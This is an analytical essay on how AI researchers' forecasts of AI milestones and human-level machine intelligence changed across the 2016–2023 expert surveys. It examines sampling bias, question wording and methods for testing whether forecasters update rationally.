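The 2016 respondents' forecasts looked excellent by Alexander's grading. Six milestones came sooner than the median answer and six came later. For a good high school history essay, the median answer was 2023, which he judged exactly right. The 2022 respondents had six more years of evidence, which should have made the task easier, but they did far worse. Nine milestones came sooner than their median answer and none came later. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

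Some of the nine had already happened before the 2022 survey. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. The survey's median answer for when AI would play well enough to win the World Series was 2027. By 2021, AI could group unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple Python programs such as a sorting algorithm, but the median answer for each was 2025.

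AI Impacts had kept these questions so that the rounds would match, and respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. ChatGPT appeared less than four months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided that it met five more of the milestones. AI hadn't reached these when people answered, so that assumption wouldn't have misled them, but the median answers still ranged from four to ten years away. The ten-year answer was for giving good replies to questions that have no settled answer.

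Showing that the poker forecast was wrong doesn't require a panel. Anyone who gave 2027 as the date for something that happened in 2019 was wrong, regardless of what she said in 2016 or whether she answered that survey. Since 2027 was the median, at least half of those who answered were wrong by eight years or more. One could argue that beating champions in an experiment isn't the same as winning a tournament. That might make the poker answer defensible, but it wouldn't change the error about the sorting algorithm.

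The ChatGPT forecasts are weaker evidence. Rational people can still be wrong about the future, and the five misses are closer to one miss than to five because a single product met all five milestones. The misses do suggest that the respondents had a poor sense of what language models were about to do.

Neither set of answers shows that anybody failed to revise a forecast. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so nearly all of those who got poker wrong had given no earlier answer. A computer vision researcher who had never heard of Pluribus was ill-informed, but she might still have been consistent. To show that she updated badly, we would need to know that she heard about Pluribus and did not change her forecast.

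This makes it more plausible that part of the correction came late. If many researchers in 2022 didn't know what AI could already do, they probably learned some things from ChatGPT that they could have learned earlier. But we can't say how many of the 13 years this accounts for, because nobody has shown that the people who were wrong about poker were the ones who gave distant dates for HLMI.

### Platt's law

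To explain how the same survey could go from so accurate to so inaccurate, Alexander suggests that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, and pick the same number whenever they are asked. For a milestone that sounds hard but doable, they might say "six years". Someone who says this in 2016 means 2022, and someone who says it in 2022 means 2028. If AI reaches the milestone in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, though both people used the same method.

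The extreme version is called Platt's law, after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away.

Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted milestone dates slipped by a median of three years. Every date would have slipped by six years if respondents had followed the law exactly, and by zero if they had kept to fixed dates and learned nothing new. The mean slip was only about one year, because three milestones moved much closer: proving publishable theorems by 29 years, matching top competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition by 24, and writing a bestselling novel by 14.

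The answers for individual milestones look more like rounding than like people half following the law, as the median suggests. In 2016 the median answer was exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 milestones. In 2022 it was exactly five years away for 16 of them and exactly ten for another six. Eight milestones moved only from 2026 to 2027 because the answer changed from "ten years" to "five years". Playing an unfamiliar computer game as well as a novice stayed at "ten years", so its date slipped by the full six years. People who think in steps of five or ten years can't express a modest change of mind. Someone whose estimate has fallen from ten years to eight will probably still say ten, so her date will move later by the full six years even though she now thinks the milestone is fewer years away.

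Predicting that a milestone is always the same number of years away isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Suppose someone believes that the breakthrough needed for HLMI has the same 2.3% chance of arriving every year, and that she'll get no warning. Her median date will stay 30 years away until it happens, but her probability of HLMI by a fixed year will fall. In 2020 she would give HLMI by 2050 a 50% chance. If it hasn't arrived by 2030, she'll give it 37%, because only twenty of the thirty years remain. This is correct updating, and her answers would match Platt's law perfectly. A slipping date is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning about a milestone that AI hasn't reached, but this argument doesn't justify answering "five years" for a milestone that AI reached two years ago.

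The constant-distance idea also affects how people describe the main result. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which first reported that round, put the 50% date for HLMI at 2059 and described timelines as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Grace and colleagues later described the change over the same period as one year, from 2061 to 2060. Both descriptions are accurate, and which is more natural depends on whether researchers think in waits or in dates.

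Over a longer period, forecasts don't follow a 30-year rule very closely. In a 1972 survey by the AI pioneer Donald Michie, the median answer was 50 years, which pointed to 2022. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that AI Impacts has kept updating, includes seven surveys from 2009 to 2013 that asked for a 50% date. The answers were between about 23 and 39 years away. In five surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2022, the waits were longer, from 37 to 56 years, but in 2023 the wait dropped to 24 years.

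The samples and definitions vary too much for a strict comparison. Many of the early respondents attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and people who choose to work on that goal probably expect it sooner. Müller and Bostrom reported a 50% date of around 2040 to 2050 from surveys in 2012 and 2013 in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is easier to achieve than HLMI. ESPAI's 2047 date falls within their range. Depending on which survey we start from, we could conclude that experts have moved their dates earlier or that they're back where they were a decade before.

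### Progress in mathematics since 2023

Alexander's grades are based on AI as it was in early 2023, when it had met neither of the survey's two mathematics milestones. The median answer for when AI would match top competitors in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, was 2051 in the 2016 survey and 2027 in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues note that in July 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The two contests differ, but the result makes 2027 look far more reasonable than 2051.

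The experts' 24-year jump seems to have been in the right direction, though they may have been guessing. A sceptic looking at the survey in 2022 could easily have taken the jump as a sign that they were guessing or had got carried away.

The 2023 respondents, who had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, still expected AI to take much longer to do research mathematics than other demanding work. They thought AI would write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

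## Whether a change in who answered explains the shift

If the 2023 survey reached people who were already more confident about AI, the HLMI date could have moved 13 years earlier without anyone revising a forecast. The organisers changed whom they invited that year, and they ran several checks on whether this affected the results.

### How the sample changed

In 2022, the organisers selected a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, leaving the other half for a different survey. AI Impacts reports that they contacted about 4,271 people, of whom 17% responded. In 2023, they wrote to every author they could find from six venues. They had 18,459 working addresses and a response rate of 15%.

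These response rates are ordinary. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and suggested a rate of about 10% for a list of more than 20,000 people. But each year, more than four in five of the people invited didn't reply. So the respondents could have changed because the organisers invited different people or because different kinds of people chose to answer.

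### Authors from the four new venues

The wider invitation list is the easier of these to check. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,895 (58%) had published at NeurIPS or ICML and would have been eligible under the 2022 rules. The other 1,375 had published only at the new venues. If the new venues caused the shift, the two groups should disagree about HLMI.

The change in who answered explains little of the shift. Grace and colleagues give the gap between the two groups' 50% dates for 38 milestones. The HLMI gap is 0.25 years, and 42% of the sample came only from the new venues, so adding those respondents moved the HLMI date by about 0.42 × 0.25, or 0.1 years. The FAOL gap is 6.3 years, which would account for about 2.6 of the 48 years by which that date moved. The gap is 4.5 years for playing all Atari games, 1.3 years for telephone banking, and under 0.6 years for each of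 the other 34 milestones.

Some of these gaps look smaller than chance alone would produce. Each task had only about 250 answers, so the two groups should have differed by a year or more on the harder ones. For proving publishable theorems, the comparison between 2022 and 2023 has a margin of error of about seven years, yet the two groups of venues differ by 0.07 years. Grace and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the gaps or say which group gave the earlier dates, so the individual figures are less trustworthy than the general finding that the groups had similar opinions.

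The check also covers only the choice of venues. The 2022 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the 2023 respondents from those venues had published there in 2022, so many authors would have differed even if the organisers had surveyed only the same two conferences.

### People who didn't reply

To learn what kinds of people didn't respond to the 2023 survey, the organisers looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

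Such differences bias the forecast only if the groups disagree about HLMI. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citation count or time in the field on HLMI forecasts, but their groups were small. They divided 229 people into four groups by citations and 208 into four groups by time in the field, or about 55 per group. Their comparison of HLMI answers between 2022 and 2023, with around 230 people in the first round and 875 in the second, has a margin of error of about five years. If opinions vary as much within the smaller groups, a comparison of two groups of 55 would have a margin of about 12 years, so junior and senior researchers could disagree by a decade without the difference being statistically significant.

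However, the shift can be accurate even if each round is biased. If industry researchers expect HLMI later than academics and respond less often in every round, both headline dates will be too early, but the difference between them will still be about right. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in response to *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a forum post presenting the results. He thought non-response was less of a problem for tracking how a community's views change than for measuring them at one time.

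This requires the pattern of non-response to stay the same, and the organisers compared respondents with non-respondents only in 2023. Other surveys show that the pattern can vary. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that, in a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents. Women would then be about 80% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, compared with 66% in ESPAI four years later. A different team ran the 2019 survey, and few women work in the field, so chance may explain some of the difference.

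### How much the share of Asian-educated respondents could matter

The largest known difference in HLMI forecasts between groups of respondents is between people who took their first degree in Asia and everyone else. In 2023, the first group expected HLMI about 11 years earlier. They made up 39% (624) of the 1,609 people whose HLMI forecasts the organisers could sort by region.

If nobody's opinion changes but the share of Asian-educated respondents rises by 10 percentage points, the headline should move earlier by roughly

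0.10 × 11 years = 1.1 years.

We don't have the share of 2022 respondents who had studied in Asia. Even if it was zero, the rise to 39% would account for about 4 of the 13 years. The true effect must be smaller, because the 2022 sample did include some of these respondents. Grace and colleagues found in all three rounds that they expected HLMI significantly sooner than respondents who had studied in North America.

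The multiplication is approximate because the headline year doesn't move exactly in proportion to the groups' shares. If the Asian-educated group's curve rose twice as steeply around 50% as the other group's, a 10-point rise in its share to 39% would shift the headline year by about 1.2 years, and a rise from zero to 39% would shift it by about 6.

A firmer limit, which holds whatever the shape of the curves, is that the headline date must fall between the two groups' 50% dates. Before the earlier date, both groups are below 50%, so their average is too. After the later date, both are above 50%, and so is their average. If these dates are 11 years apart, even replacing a sample that has no Asian-educated respondents with one made up entirely of them couldn't move the headline date by 13 years.

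The 11-year gap is an estimate, and it may have been different in 2022. But the gap would have to be 130 years for a 10-point rise in the Asian-educated share to produce the whole shift.

### Reweighting to a fixed population

Reweighting can extend the same reasoning to several traits at once. An analyst divides each round's respondents into groups by those traits, chooses a fixed share for every group, and averages the groups' forecasts using the same shares in both rounds. A change in the mix of groups then can't affect the result.

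For example, suppose 30% of the first sample studied in Asia and give HLMI by 2047 a 40% chance, while the others give it 30%. The average is 33%. In the next round, both groups' estimates are 10 points higher and the Asian-educated share has grown to 40%, so the average is 44%, a raw shift of 11 points. With the first round's shares, the second average would be 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 40% = 43%, a shift of 10 points, which matches the rise within each group.

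Reweighting can also correct for people who didn't reply. If people who studied in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person, they made up about 46% of those invited in 2023, not 39%. Giving them their full weight would make the headline about 0.8 years earlier. AI Impacts draws the same conclusion about the direction, that an unbiased survey would have found HLMI to be sooner. (The 84% refers to people in Asia and the 11 years to people who studied there, so the calculation treats these as the same group.)

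Grace and colleagues don't reweight their results. Joshua Blake asked for this in the forum discussion, though he expected the effects to be small. Outsiders could do some of the reweighting, because the organisers have published anonymised responses from both rounds, and AI Impacts released the code for a reanalysis of the 2023 data in December 2024.

The 2022 data limit how well we can test whether a change in respondents explains the shift. AI Impacts' questionnaire for that round asked where people worked and in which region they took their first degree, but not their sex, citation count or the year they started a PhD. The organisers looked up those three facts only for part of the 2023 sample. The questions about workplace and region came at the end, and 73% of the 2022 respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. The HLMI question came first, so many people who count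 towards the 2022 headline result can't be grouped by workplace or region.

Both rounds also asked how much people had thought about when HLMI would arrive, but this answer is a poor choice for reweighting because ChatGPT probably made many researchers think about HLMI for the first time. If someone went from "a little" thought to "a lot" and revised her forecast along the way, reweighting would treat her as a different kind of respondent and remove part of the change we want to measure. The safest traits to use are those that news can't alter, such as where someone took her first degree.

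### Following groups when nobody answers twice

Fixed traits also let an analyst imitate a panel. In 1985 the economist Angus Deaton proposed grouping respondents in repeated cross-sections by something that never changes, such as year of birth, and following each group's average from round to round as if it were one person. This method is now called a pseudo-panel.

Researchers who started a PhD in 2015, for instance, will always belong to the 2015 cohort. If each survey draws a random sample of them, the change in the average answer between surveys estimates the cohort's average revision, even if nobody answers twice. Each average contains sampling error, which could look like a change of opinion, so Deaton's method estimates that error from the variation within each group and corrects for it.

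We can't build a pseudo-panel of PhD cohorts from ESPAI's public data, because the 2022 questionnaire had no question about PhD year. It had one about how long people had worked in their main area, which would let us work out when they started, but that question was in one of three blocks that shared a single slot in the survey, so most respondents probably never saw it.

Region of first degree would work better. If 73% of the 461 people with usable HLMI answers in 2022 gave their region, and they were evenly divided between Asia, Europe and North America, there would be about 110 in each group. The 2023 groups each have at least 414 people. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 points, we could estimate the change in each region's average to within about 6 points either way. The probability of HLMI by 2047 rose by 12 to 17 points overall, so that precision should be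 enough to tell whether the average rose in all three regions or only in some.

A pseudo-panel works only if each group has the same members in every round. ESPAI's groups change somewhat because the organisers invite only recent authors. New authors enter a group, and people leave it when they stop publishing, perhaps because they have joined a company that keeps its work secret. Even with stable groups, the method would recover only each group's average revision.

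### Differences that nobody measured

Neither method can adjust for traits missing from the data. The most worrying of these is enthusiasm about AI, which affects forecasts directly and may also affect whether people answer AI surveys.

Suppose 30% of the 2022 respondents were enthusiasts who gave HLMI by 2047 a 65% chance, and the rest gave it 20%. The average would be 33.5%, close to the actual forecast that year. For the average to reach 50% in 2023 without anyone changing their mind, enthusiasts would have to make up two thirds of the sample. If the pool of researchers had stayed the same, the enthusiasts' response rate relative to everyone else's would have had to rise by a factor of 4.7 in 14 months.

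That would be a very large change. The biggest difference in response that the organisers measured was a factor of about 1.6, between industry and other researchers. Christiano argued that even a threefold difference would be implausible when the invitation mentioned only progress in AI, and he expected something closer to 1.5, though he was discussing concern about AI risk rather than expectations about HLMI. In the example, a 1.5-fold increase in enthusiasts' relative willingness to respond would raise the average by about 4 points, a quarter of the rise.

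We can also calculate the most that people with a special interest in the question could have raised the average. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them had given a 100% chance of HLMI by 2047, leaving them out would lower the average from 50% to about 46%. This doesn't rule out an effect from a larger group who were newly excited about AI but had never thought hard about dates.

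### Newcomers

The boom in AI could also have changed the pool of researchers by drawing in people who expect rapid progress. ChatGPT can't have drawn in many of those invited to the 2023 round, because they had all published at conferences in 2022, and those conferences had chosen their papers before ChatGPT came out at the end of that November.

Earlier advances had been attracting people to the field for years, but the 2022 sample included newcomers too. Newcomers could explain the shift only if there were many more of them in 2023, or if they were much more confident than those in 2022. The problem may be greater in later rounds. If the organisers kept the same rule in 2024, they invited people who had published in 2023, and by then researchers drawn in by ChatGPT could have had papers accepted.

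### Sceptics who stop answering

Researchers who think talk of HLMI is hype may have tired of it during 2023 and ignored the survey. The organisers have answered this kind of objection mainly for their questions about extinction, but much of their answer also applies to timing. The invitation doesn't mention HLMI or risk. AI Impacts also reports that about 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything, and that hardly anyone dropped out afterwards. In 2022 the organisers varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation and saw no systematic effect on the response rate.

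This is good evidence against the idea that people left once they saw the questions, but weaker evidence against their having deleted the email, since the invitation linked to earlier, widely publicized surveys.

In 2024 the organisers gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why. Only 12 people used it, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. A small informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions. AI Impacts doubts that the figure is so high, and says the effect would be small anyway.

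Whether the effect would be small depends on how many objectors would otherwise have answered. If they made up 10% of non-respondents in 2023, there would be about 1,570 of them. At the usual response rate of 15%, about 235 would have answered. If each had given HLMI by 2047 a 15% chance, including them would lower the average from 50% to about 47%. If all 1,570 would have answered, the average would fall to about 37%, which would cancel most of the shift. This second case is extreme, because most people ignore surveys for ordinary reasons, and it would matter for the shift only if the objectors had been willing to answer in 2022.

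One critic on the forum thought a 15% response rate was too low to rule out serious bias, noting that leading medical journals ask for at least 60%. She suggested inviting fewer people and paying each $100. Grace replied that the team had tried $100 and that, if anything, it lowered the response rate. AI Impacts still lists non-response among the survey's main weaknesses, and proposes paying some people much more than $50 to see whether reluctant respondents give different answers. The organisers would have to do this in two rounds to show whether non-response affected a shift, because sceptics who stay away in equal numbers both times have little effect on the change.

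## Comparisons inside a single survey: wording, calculation and date of answer

Any comparison between two rounds of ESPAI has to allow for different people having answered. Within one round, the organisers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. The groups then differ only by chance, so a large gap between their answers must come from the question.

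### The same question asked in two ways

In 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities framing, where they supply the years, and 837 answered it in the fixed-years framing, where they supply the probabilities. Grace and colleagues found that the first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, and the second group's after 34 years.

The fitted curves didn't create this gap, because it is just as large in the raw answers tabulated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. A coherent forecaster has one probability for each date, so she should give the same curve under either wording.

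This complicates any test of updating, because the martingale rule assumes that a forecaster has a probability to revise. If her forecast depends this much on the wording, it isn't clear which of her answers the rule should apply to. Adamczewski notes that purists might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable".

This wording effect could also mislead anyone who matched respondents across ESPAI rounds. If the organisers draw the wording at random each time, about a quarter of returning respondents will switch from fixed years to fixed probabilities, and their forecast wait could halve without any news. Another quarter will switch the other way, and theirs could double.

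### When a wording effect cancels out

A question's wording can bias the answers in every round and still leave the shift between rounds accurate. This happens if the organisers use the same wordings each time and give each one to the same share of respondents, and if each wording's effect on the answers stays the same size.

ESPAI's surveys compare well on wording and on the share of respondents given each framing, because the HLMI question hasn't changed and the organisers split respondents evenly between the two framings. With 461 usable HLMI answers in 2022, chance could have made the split uneven by about 5 percentage points. The two framings gave answers 17 years apart in 2023, so an imbalance of that size would move the headline estimate by roughly 0.05 × 17, or 0.85 years. Even if everybody in 2023 had seen the fixed-years framing, the forecast wait for HLMI would have been 34 years,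 still shorter than the 37 years from both framings combined in 2022.

It is harder to know whether the effect stayed the same size. Suppose the fixed-years framing doubles the wait people report, and news then cuts the wait they have in mind from 30 years to 20. Answers would fall from 30 to 20 in the fixed-probabilities framing and from 60 to 40 in the fixed-years framing. Both groups learned the same thing, and both sets of answers fell by a third, but the drop is 10 years in the first framing and 20 in the second.

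The horizons in the question may also act as anchors. Someone with no firm view may take "10, 20 and 40 years" as a hint about the sensible range and spread her probabilities across it. Since the horizons move forward with each survey, she would give similar answers every time, and the survey would understate how far opinion had moved. This effect could hide a shift towards earlier dates but couldn't produce one.

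The safest comparison uses the same framing in both rounds. Grace and colleagues tested the change in the fixed-probabilities answers for significance, and found that the typical wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). They don't report the same test for the fixed-years framing, but the wait under that framing must have fallen too. The fixed-years framing produced the later forecasts in both years, so its wait in 2022 was above the combined figure of 37 years, and by 2023 it was 34.

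### All tasks and all occupations

The gap between the two questions about full automation is far larger. In 2023 the 50% date for FAOL was about 70 years later than the one for HLMI. Yet if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date.

Respondents' answers imply the reverse. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the fixed-years answers, respondents asked about HLMI gave it an average chance of 35% within 20 years, while those asked about FAOL gave it 12%. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the second group would presumably have said about 35% if asked about HLMI, and some of them would then have contradicted themselves. A single round can therefore reveal a kind of irrationality, inconsistency between beliefs held at the same time, but not how people respond to news.

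Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but this difference probably doesn't explain the gap. It would do so only if respondents put the chance of avoiding a major disruption to science within 20 years at about 12/35, or 34%, which seems implausibly low.

The order of the questions may matter more. Respondents estimate FAOL only after considering particular occupations, and thinking about one that is hard to automate could make full automation seem further away. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap.

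The size of the gap also varied, from 75 years in 2016 to 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The effect looked constant as a proportion between 2022 and 2023, since both waits fell by 35%. But between 2016 and 2022 both the gap and the ratio grew, because the wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 37 while the wait for FAOL rose from 120 years to 142. Chance may account for some of this, because FAOL had at most 97 answers in 2016 and only 202 in 2022. Still, someone who saw only the HLMI results would conclude that researchers had become slightly more confident over those six years, when the FAOL results suggest the opposite.

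Most people see only the HLMI results. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported an HLMI or FAOL date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### How the calculation affects the headline

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the published dates depended on the organisers' methods. His preferred version combines the answers to the two questions with equal weight, replaces the gamma distributions with more flexible curves, and takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean.

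| Questions | Curves | Combined by | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The choice of curve has very little effect on the combined forecast. Adamczewski judges more than 15% of the gamma fits extremely poor. In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But his flexible curves, which pass through every point exactly, produce almost the same forecast. Most of the gamma fits were acceptable, and the bad ones missed badly only at the 10% or 90% points, which have less influence on the headline year than the 50% point.

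Choosing between the mean and the median makes a bigger difference. In the fixed-years answers, the mean probability of HLMI within ten years was 18% and the median was 10%. For FAOL, the mean was 6% and the median was zero. A minority who give high probabilities pull the mean up at early dates, and a minority of sceptics pull it down at late ones, so the median curve starts lower, climbs faster and ends higher. The median therefore makes the field look more certain about the timing than the mean does.

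Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it partly because the median of the probabilities and the median of the years give the same curve. The median may well be better for describing what a typical expert thinks. But the mean is better for studying updating, because the mean of rational forecasters' probabilities can't drift predictably if they are right about what news to expect, whereas the median can.

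He also considered averaging the logarithms of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 3.2%. If the first person answers 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, but the log-odds result falls to about 1.0%. This method fails on ESPAI's data because a single answer of zero or 100% can determine the result regardless of the other answers. It would also be a bad basis for testing updating, since even a rational forecaster's log-odds can drift.

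Averaging the years is the worst option. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. Four "never" answers would be enough to produce this mean, because the organisers recorded each as 100 million years. In 2022 they had recorded "never" as the largest number any other respondent gave, so comparing average years between the rounds would mostly measure the change in coding. The published curves largely avoid the problem, because someone who says "never" adds almost nothing to the probability for this century under either rule.

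### Whether the 2022–2023 shift survives

Adamczewski used only the 2023 data, so his reanalysis doesn't test the shift directly. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced his report and is not a second analysis.

The best evidence that the shift doesn't depend on the organisers' calculation is the significance test, which uses no fitted curves or averaged probabilities. But it compares waits, meaning years until the milestone, and a researcher whose expected date hadn't changed would have reported a wait 1.2 years shorter in 2023. After subtracting that, the typical date for HLMI moved about 11 years earlier, close to the published 13. The wait for FAOL fell by 37.5 years, with an interval from 13 to 62, and even the low end is well above 1.2 years.

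The results for narrow tasks are more fragile. Waits became significantly shorter for seven of the 32 tasks, but for six of these the confidence interval includes a reduction of 1.2 years, which is what we'd see if nobody had changed their predicted date. The exception is writing a bestselling novel, where the wait fell by 6.1 years.

A change of method between rounds could shift the results by itself. Adamczewski says that AI Impacts plans to use his code for future surveys. If it also adopted his preferred summary, the headline date from the 2023 survey would change from 2047 to 2073. A reader who compared a new result with the old figure of 2047 could then see a date decades later, even if the experts' forecasts had not changed. To prevent this, the organisers would need to recalculate every earlier round in the same way.

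### Answers before and after o3

A survey can also produce a before-and-after comparison by accident, if important news arrives while the survey is open. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. Partway through the survey, on 20 December, OpenAI announced a new model, o3.

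The announcement was directly relevant to one question, which asked for the best score AI would reach on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The record had been 2%. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3, and AI Digest listed it at 24%, its best guess after allowing for how much the run might have cost. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the median forecast made before the announcement was below o3's score. Later forecasts were much higher, and answers to the survey's other questions also generally became more bullish.

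The eventual score was 40.7%. Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, says the median forecast was about 30% too low before o3 and about 10% too high afterwards. These must be percentage points, because a forecast 30% smaller than 40.7% would be 28%, which o3 wouldn't have passed. The medians were therefore roughly 11% and 51%, a rise of 40 points within a seven-week survey.

This design links a shift in forecasts to a particular piece of news much more closely than ESPAI can. ESPAI's rounds were 14 months apart, and a great deal happened in between. AI Digest's respondents all forecast the same benchmark for the same date, so their answers can be compared without adjusting for a moving horizon, and other developments had only a few weeks to change people's minds.

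However, different people answered before and after the o3 announcement, and nobody assigned them to the two groups at random. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters before the announcement and 275 after it. AI Digest recruited through Twitter, a mailing list and personal networks. Early respondents may have been loyal readers, while some later ones may have come because they were excited about o3. Well-known researchers also shared their forecasts, which could have brought in followers with similar views. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had registered her predictions on 13 December, a week before the announcement.

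AI Digest also changed the questionnaire by adding o3's results to the reference scores shown to respondents. Epoch AI says this happened several weeks after the survey opened. Later respondents could therefore see the new score even if they had missed the announcement, while some who answered shortly after the announcement may have seen only the old one. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the news with the effect of the changed questionnaire.

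Even so, differences between the groups can't explain the whole gap. The question asked for the best score by the end of 2025, which could only rise. Anyone who had forecast 11% and accepted o3's result would have had to raise their forecast to at least 24%, which accounts for 13 of the 40 points. The other 27 could come from people expecting further progress or from more confident people answering later. However, Binksmith and colleagues marked o3's score as unconfirmed because of uncertainty over its cost, so a few respondents may have had reason to discount it.

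One survey question could help to separate these explanations. It asked what share of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and o3 gave people little reason to change their answer. If late respondents also gave much higher figures in response to this question, they were probably a different kind of respondent. The background questions, on when HLMI would arrive and on experience in AI, would allow a similar check.

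Epoch AI interprets the later forecasts as slight overupdating, but one outcome is weak evidence for this, because even a well-calibrated median is too high half the time. AI Digest also based its 24% on OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch AI's tests, which determined the final result, gave o3 about 19%. Forecasters who extrapolated sensibly from 24% would therefore have ended up too high. All 275 forecasters were also responding to the same announcement, so their shared error counts as roughly one mistake.

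The result may not hold for ESPAI's population either. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected HLMI by 2030. They follow AI forecasts closely and probably hear about a new model within hours.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later survey that also allows this kind of comparison. It opened on 20 April 2026 and asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete. On 8 May, while people were still answering, the evaluation group METR published a new result for Anthropic's Mythos model on the benchmark used in the question. Organisers can prepare for such news by sending invitations in random order over several weeks. They could then compare people by when they were invited, which is random, instead of by when they chose to answer.

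## What panels of economic forecasters show that averages hide

The evidence so far comes from comparing different people's answers. Economists can do better because they have linked each person's forecasts over time for decades, notably in the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose records go back to 1968. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) describes the survey. Each quarter, around 40 forecasters predict quantities such as output, inflation and unemployment for the current quarter and the next four. They answer anonymously, but each has an identification number, so researchers can see how one person's forecast for a given quarter changes from survey to survey.

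### Tests that follow one forecaster

Suppose a forecaster makes three successive forecasts, F₁, F₂ and F₃, of the same quantity x, such as inflation in 2028. Her revisions are R₂ = F₂ − F₁ and R₃ = F₃ − F₂. She already knew R₂ when she made her second forecast, so if she used her information well, R₂ can't help anyone predict R₃. In the regression

R₃ = a + b × R₂ + surprise,

a and b should both be zero. If b is 0.5 and she has just raised her forecast by one point, she can expect to raise it by another half point next time, and she should have done so already.

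In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) ran tests of this kind on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Revisions were positively correlated in 50 of the 51 tests. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had earlier examined about 1,200 forecast revisions from 1978 to 1982 and concluded that forecasters processed news slowly, in a pattern that suggested a dislike of large, rapid changes.

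Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare revisions with errors instead:

x − F₂ = a + b × R₂ + surprise.

The left side is the forecast error. If b is positive, the outcome tends to be higher than the new forecast after forecasters revise upward, so they revised too little; a negative b means they revised too much. Coibion and Gorodnichenko developed the test for average forecasts, but it can also be run on one person's forecasts.

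Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003) explain in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* that the two regressions are closely related. Once the true figure comes out, the forecast becomes that figure, so today's error is the sum of the revisions still to come. If someone forecasts 2%, then 2.5%, then 3%, and the outcome is 3.2%, the error in her first forecast is 1.2 points, or 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2. A revision that predicts the final error must therefore also predict at least one later revision.

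Augenblick and Rabin's test, which compares movement with the fall in uncertainty, is for probabilities. For a single revision from p₁ to p₂, Augenblick and Rabin show that movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to

(2p₁ − 1) × (p₁ − p₂).

This should average zero. It tends to be negative if a forecaster underreacts and positive if she overreacts, because overreaction takes her probabilities too far towards zero or 100% and they then drift back towards 50%. When p₁ is exactly 50%, the result is zero whatever she does next, so the test can't detect a bad revision from there.

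| Test | What to calculate | Result if rational | Minimum data per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Slope of the latest revision on the one before | 0 | Three forecasts of one event |
| Coibion and Gorodnichenko | Slope of the error on the latest revision | 0 | Two forecasts of one event, and its outcome |
| Augenblick and Rabin | Movement minus the fall in uncertainty | 0 on average | Two probabilities for one event |

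### Why the average of rational forecasts moves too slowly

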